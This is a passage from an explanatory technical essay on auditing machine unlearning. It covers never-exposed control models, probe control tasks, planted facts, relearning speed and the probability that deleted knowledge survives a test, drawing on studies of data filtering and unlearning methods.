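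The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. In one, Hsu and colleagues removed 100 of 1,000 pictures with a method based on a linear approximation of the network. On four standard accuracy measures, the resulting model differed from the retrained model by only 3.2 percentage points on average. But with noise of 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, 48 per cent of the forgotten pictures had a ratio above 1. Both models, however, had first trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, from which the 1,000 pictures came. If that training included the forgotten pictures, the "retrained" model had seen them too.

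A second experiment, which trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, avoids this problem. The researchers removed 2,000 pictures, half of one class's training examples. One method they tested, noisy gradient descent, continues training on the remaining pictures and adds random noise to each update. When noise at a level of 0.013 was added to the pictures, 8.5 per cent of the forgotten pictures had a ratio above 1, but the average ratio in the table suggests the opposite. RURK, the researchers' own method, trains the model not to recognise altered copies of the forgotten pictures.

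| Model | Recognised, unaltered | Recognised, noise 0.0125 | Recognised, noise 0.0314 | Disagreement with retrained model, unaltered | Disagreement, noise 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 83% | 10% | 26% |
| Retrained | 90% | 85% | 73% | – | – |
| Noisy gradient descent | 86% | 50% | 9% | 18% | 80% |
| RURK | 89% | 77% | 38% | 15% | 53% |

The retrained model recognises 90 per cent of the forgotten pictures because it has learned the class from other examples. After noisy gradient descent, the model recognises far fewer altered pictures than the retrained one does. It is more reliable than the retrained model on a few altered pictures but less reliable on many others, so it would be misleading to say that it simply kept too much knowledge.

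These comparisons also lack a measure of retraining noise. Hsu and colleagues leave the retrained model out of their charts because its ratio with itself is always 1. A second retrained model would probably have ratios above 1 for some pictures and below 1 for others. Without a second retrained model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 8.5 per cent comes from the deleted data. The study covers only image classifiers, and Hsu and colleagues leave extending it to generated text as an open problem.

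RURK had the smallest average gap on the four standard accuracy measures, 2.65 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it, which makes sense if the only concern is whether someone can still recover a forgotten picture. But lowering the ratio also makes the model less like a retrained one. On the forgotten pictures, with or without noise, the original model, from which nothing had been removed, agreed with the retrained model more often than the RURK model did.

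## What never-exposed control models can show about absence

An auditor may get Ilse Brandt's street out of an unlearned model even if the model did not retain it, because the question contained a hint or the model guessed well. To measure how often this happens, the auditor can run the same test on control models that were never trained on her documents. The share of these models in which the test appears to find her street is the test's false-positive rate.

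### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. If a probe can predict where people live from the activations, the model seems to contain that information. But the auditor has to train the probe on examples labelled with the correct answers, in this case where each person lives.

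In the smallest case, a model has two activations, which are (1, 0) for Ilse Brandt's name and (0, 1) for Ada's. The auditor labels Ada 1 because she lives in Lisbon and Ilse 0 because she doesn't. A probe that outputs the second number matches both labels. If the auditor swaps the labels, a probe that outputs the first number matches them. The activations only distinguish the two names, and the probe learned where each woman lives from its labels, so it would do equally well on a model whose training data never mentioned either woman. With 1,000 activations, a linear probe can usually fit arbitrary labels for hundreds of names.

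Testing the probe on new sentences about the same people doesn't expose the mistake, because the same names produce similar activations. The auditor has to test it on people who weren't in its training examples. Even then, the probe may beat chance because a surname suggests a region, and the auditor can measure how much this helps only by running the same test on never-exposed models.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a check that takes less compute. They give each word a random label, keep it the same wherever the word appears, and train the probe on these labels too. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on the random ones, most of its success may come from memorising.

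In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), this check prevented six false discoveries. Probes on six language models seemed to decode an object's colour, with the right answer among their ten best guesses at least 82 per cent of the time. But there were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which ones were common. Probes trained on the control labels did as well or better, scoring 88 per cent for one Llama model, compared with 82 per cent for the real labels.

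A control with random labels doesn't completely isolate the probe's own contribution to accuracy, because accuracy on those labels also depends on the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. With a never-exposed model, the auditor can keep the real labels and change only the model.

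Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did this for medicine by filtering medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet a linear probe separated medical words from other words almost as well in the filtered models as in a model trained on everything. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because the filtered models separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, probes on the filtered models did poorly at separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease. An auditor who took the first probe's success as a sign of medical knowledge would therefore get false positives from the controls.

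### How likely the knowledge is after a pass

Never-exposed controls can't show how often a test misses knowledge that is there. A test that always reports "nothing found" gives the correct result on every control. To measure misses, the auditor has to plant knowledge, for example by training models on invented addresses, and count how many of those addresses the test finds.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models still hold an address. The test passes 95 per cent of the models without it and catches 70 per cent of the models with it. Then 475 models without the address pass, and so do 150 models with it. Of the 625 that pass, 24 per cent hold the address. If the test instead catches 95 per cent of the models with the address, only 25 of them pass, and they make up 5 per cent of the 500 models that pass.

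In general, let $\pi$ be the probability before the test that the knowledge is there, $s$ the share of planted cases that the test catches, and $c$ the share of controls that pass. Then

$$\Pr[\text{knowledge present} \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)c}$$

The starting probability matters a great deal, as the table shows for $c = 0.95$.

| Probability before the test | After a pass, 70% detection | After a pass, 95% detection |
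|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 24% | 5% |
| 90% | 74% | 32% |

A higher pass rate among controls hardly helps. If every control passed, the 24 per cent would fall only to 23. If nobody has measured how often the test detects retained knowledge, the figure can't be calculated. Starting from even odds, it could be anywhere from zero, if the test catches every case, to 51 per cent, if it catches none.

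A detection rate also applies only to knowledge that resembles the planted kind. Yang and Yeung's ranking test caught every model that openly held the invented facts but missed most of those that suppressed them. Its acceptance rate was 44 out of 45 for reference models and 28 out of 45 for suppressed ones. If a model is equally likely to be either, there is a 39 per cent chance that the facts are still there after a pass. Planted facts can also be too easy to find because the model learned them recently or from many documents. A test that detects an address learned last week from 1,000 documents may miss one learned from three documents early in training.

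### How many controls and planted facts

An auditor can score the released model and $n$ controls on how strongly each prefers Ilse Brandt's real address to invented ones. By the same reasoning as in Yang and Yeung's ranking test, even a released model that comes first can't have a p-value lower than

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With three controls, this is 25 per cent. The auditor needs 19 to reach 5 per cent.

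Comparing her real address with 19 invented ones inside a single model takes less compute, but it doesn't account for the newspaper article about her garden. If the model learned her address from the article, it will rank the address above all the invented ones, and the auditor will wrongly attribute this to the three deleted documents. Control models trained on the same article would also rank her address first, so the released model would not differ from them.

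Measuring detection takes more cases than one might expect. If a test catches all $N$ planted facts, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If the test catches 20 out of 20 facts, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 14 per cent, because a test that misses 14 per cent of facts still has about a one in twenty chance of catching 20 in a row. If the knowledge is equally likely to be present or absent before the test, and 95 per cent of controls pass, a pass could still leave a 13 per cent chance that the knowledge is there. To lower the limit to 5 per cent, the test must catch 59 out of 59, and for 1 per cent, 299 out of 299.

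Planting many facts in one model saves training runs, but the results are not fully independent. If something about that run makes its facts easy to extract, it will affect all 59.

### Language models trained without dangerous biology

Few researchers train large control models, because each one takes a full training run. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all their data and others without text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a relatively harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

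Their filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that another language model extracted from research papers. The strong version removes every document that contains two or more of these terms. This removes about 8.4 per cent of the main training data and 9.4 per cent of a smaller, selected set used in the final training stage. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A weaker version uses a classifier in the final training stage to keep harmless documents that the blocklist flagged.

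| Test | All data | Strong filter | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

Filtering reduced the model's score to chance when it rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, but the filtered model still scored ten points above chance on multiple choice. A multiple-choice score of 35 per cent from an unlearned model of the same kind is therefore not evidence of leftover knowledge.

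Guessing probably explains part of the ten points. Three larger models shown only the answer choices picked the right one 50 to 55 per cent of the time, and always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, and the table's multiple-choice scores exclude them, but questions that only one or two models guessed correctly stayed in. The rest of the ten points may come from general biology or from documents the filter missed.

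Stronger tests also produced false alarms on the filtered models. In one, the researchers searched for changes to a model's activations that made it answer 32 sample questions correctly. The same changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their scores when they rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the search found a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. In another experiment, they added deliberately false biology texts to the training data, and the filtered models' scores often went up, although these texts shouldn't teach correct answers. Someone who had seen such an increase only in an unlearned model might have concluded that the model still had the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

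Further training revealed a difference between models that a simple test had missed. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of unwanted text. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking at first lowered scores slightly more than filtering did. But after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. That text was unrelated to dangerous biology, so the circuit-broken models had most likely held the knowledge all along.

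The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with the competing safeguards did. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a very large amount, but they expect suitable text to be hard to obtain; creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. They warn that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attack might extract.

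The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so their ignorance no longer mattered much. This result gives experimental support to Shumailov and colleagues' argument about tigers, and it limits what any control can show about a model with access to a search engine. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of safety research, draws the same conclusion about filtering in general. Circuit breaking made it harder for the filtered models to use the abstracts, but no defence withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

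### Relearning speed

An auditor can also train the unlearned model on the deleted facts and check whether it learns them faster than a never-exposed model does. The comparison is necessary because any model will eventually learn the facts, including one that has never seen them before.

Common unlearning methods do badly on this test. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three existing methods rapidly recovered facts about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still fell short of retraining.

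*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows that the gap can persist even when a model's outputs closely match those of a never-exposed one. The researchers trained two student models to copy the outputs of a never-exposed model. One student started from the weights of the original model, which had learned the unwanted material, and the other started from random weights. Over 500 steps of training on the unwanted material, the student with random starting weights learned it at nearly the same speed as the never-exposed model. The student that started from the original weights relearned it faster.

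Rathi and Radford found that a model with a worse initial score can even need less training to catch up. They compared their filtered models with one treated by RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. Before further training, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models. Yet among models with 1.8 billion weights, it needed the least further training to match a model trained on everything.

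| How the medical content was removed | Tokens needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 1 |
| Filtering out whole documents | 1.5 |
| Reading medical words but not training to predict them | 3 |
| Replacing medical words with a placeholder | 13 |

If a model produces Ilse Brandt's address after training on text that doesn't contain the deleted facts, it can't have learned the address from that text. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with a similar sentence structure to the deleted data revived it more effectively than text on the same topic. An auditor who used only other articles about the parish could therefore miss her address.

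### What makes a control a fair match

Ideally, a control would differ from the original model only in the material to be removed. The filtered models in the table above are all controls for medical knowledge, yet the amount of training they need to relearn it differs by a factor of almost nine. The RMU model looks nearly as good as never-exposed when compared with the model trained without whole documents, but much worse when compared with the one trained on text with placeholders.

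Leaks in the filter help explain such differences. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents. A filter that removes only documents about medicine can likewise leave medical sentences in documents about other subjects. At the largest scale, the model trained with whole documents removed predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For the model trained with placeholders, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. The model trained with medical words as context, but not trained to predict them, isn't strictly never-exposed, since it could still learn something from them.

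Filtering can also remove too much. O'Brien and colleagues kept the architecture and the number of training tokens the same, but their strong filter also removed many harmless scientific documents, so some of the drop in the biology score may reflect less exposure to science in general. They ruled out another explanation, that the filter had left the models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. Extra practice with the format raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the gap remained.

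A speech recognition experiment shows why a control's other training matters. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption by training models on German and then abruptly switching to French. The models' accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, barely above the 25.4 per cent measured with shuffled inputs. Their accuracy on French reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for models trained only on French.

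By these measures, the German was gone. But when trained on German again, these models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only models. To check whether any earlier language would have helped, the researchers also tested models that had switched from English to French. The models with early German training needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than these. So if a French-only model needs 1,000 steps, one that started with English needs about 983 and one that started with German needs about 857, which means that most of the advantage came from German specifically.

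The same control changed the conclusion of another measurement. The researchers measured how closely the models' activations resembled those of German-only models, relative to what they would expect from models of two different languages. The former German models scored 8.3 per cent and the former English models scored 6.3 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Without the English control, most of the former German models' resemblance would have looked like memory of German.

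Even the faster relearning doesn't show that the models had kept German words. The advantage shrank most when Plantinga and colleagues swapped the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, with those of French-only models. Relearning speed can therefore show that earlier training left an influence, but not that any particular fact survived.

An untrained network is a still less suitable baseline. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned networks until they stopped using some rules of an artificial grammar, then retrained them on the full grammar. When retraining began soon after the networks stopped using the rules, they relearned many of them much faster than a network with random weights learned them. But the untrained network also lacked the rules that the fine-tuned networks had kept, and those rules might have made relearning easier.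 After much longer fine-tuning, the networks relearned several rules more slowly than the untrained network learned them, so the comparison could have missed a small remaining trace. Networks trained from the start on only the kept rules would be a better baseline.

Controls should also match the released model in size and in any later training. If the developer has trained the released model to refuse questions about private individuals, the controls need the same refusal training. Measuring retraining noise also requires training controls with several random seeds. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three models per condition. O'Brien and colleagues released only one model for each combination of filters, understandably, since one training run took about five days on 128 GPUs. Training nineteen controls on the same machines would have taken over three months.

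### How much weight a match can bear

The best argument for controls is that test results are hard to interpret without them. A score of 35 per cent on dangerous biology, or a probe that recognises medical words, can look like evidence of knowledge until a never-exposed model produces the same result. A control is also trained on all the remaining data, so the developer won't have to make the released model more ignorant about Ada than retraining would. No other baseline accounts for the remaining data as directly.

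But a match shows only that the released model revealed no more than the controls under that test. The speech models matched on accuracy in both languages but differed in relearning. The student model in the distillation experiment matched on outputs but also differed in relearning. A match is stronger evidence if the test includes further training and detects a high proportion of facts planted under realistic conditions. The auditor can then use the formula to estimate how likely the deleted documents are to have left knowledge behind.

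That estimate still doesn't cover the knowledge the controls contain, for instance from the newspaper article, so the auditor should report the controls' scores as well as the difference. The developer shouldn't choose the controls, because they could pick ones that reveal a lot, much as they could pick a favourable retraining.

### Models too large to retrain

For the largest commercial models, training even one matched control would cost far too much for a deletion request. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't treat those models as known controls.

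Many unlearning experiments replace the never-exposed control with a model that takes less compute to train. *Cascade* (2026) starts from finished Llama and Qwen models, fine-tunes them on a benchmark's data, and describes the "Retrained" model, which is fine-tuned only on the data to be kept, as an approximate ideal. This works well for TOFU because the finished models are unlikely to have learned about its fictional authors. It works less well for the cybersecurity questions, because Llama and Qwen were presumably already trained on text about that subject, so leaving it out of the fine-tuning doesn't make them never-exposed.

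Smaller models of the same design can show whether a test works at all, but the error rates measured on them may not hold for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that as size increased, the RMU model's disadvantage in relearning grew, while the difference between probes on filtered and unfiltered models shrank. An auditor would need results at several sizes and some reason to expect the trend to continue.

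An older model can sometimes serve as a control because its training ended before the material appeared. O'Brien and colleagues used this reasoning when they looked for guessable questions. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024, so the model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. This method requires a reliable publication date, and the older model may differ from the released one in almost every other way.

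Invented addresses avoid these differences because the auditor can test them on the released model itself. A developer could also plant some in the training data, in three documents each, and later measure how many the test finds. But no newspaper article describes the garden at an invented address, so these tests can't show what a model trained without the three documents would have learned about Ilse Brandt.
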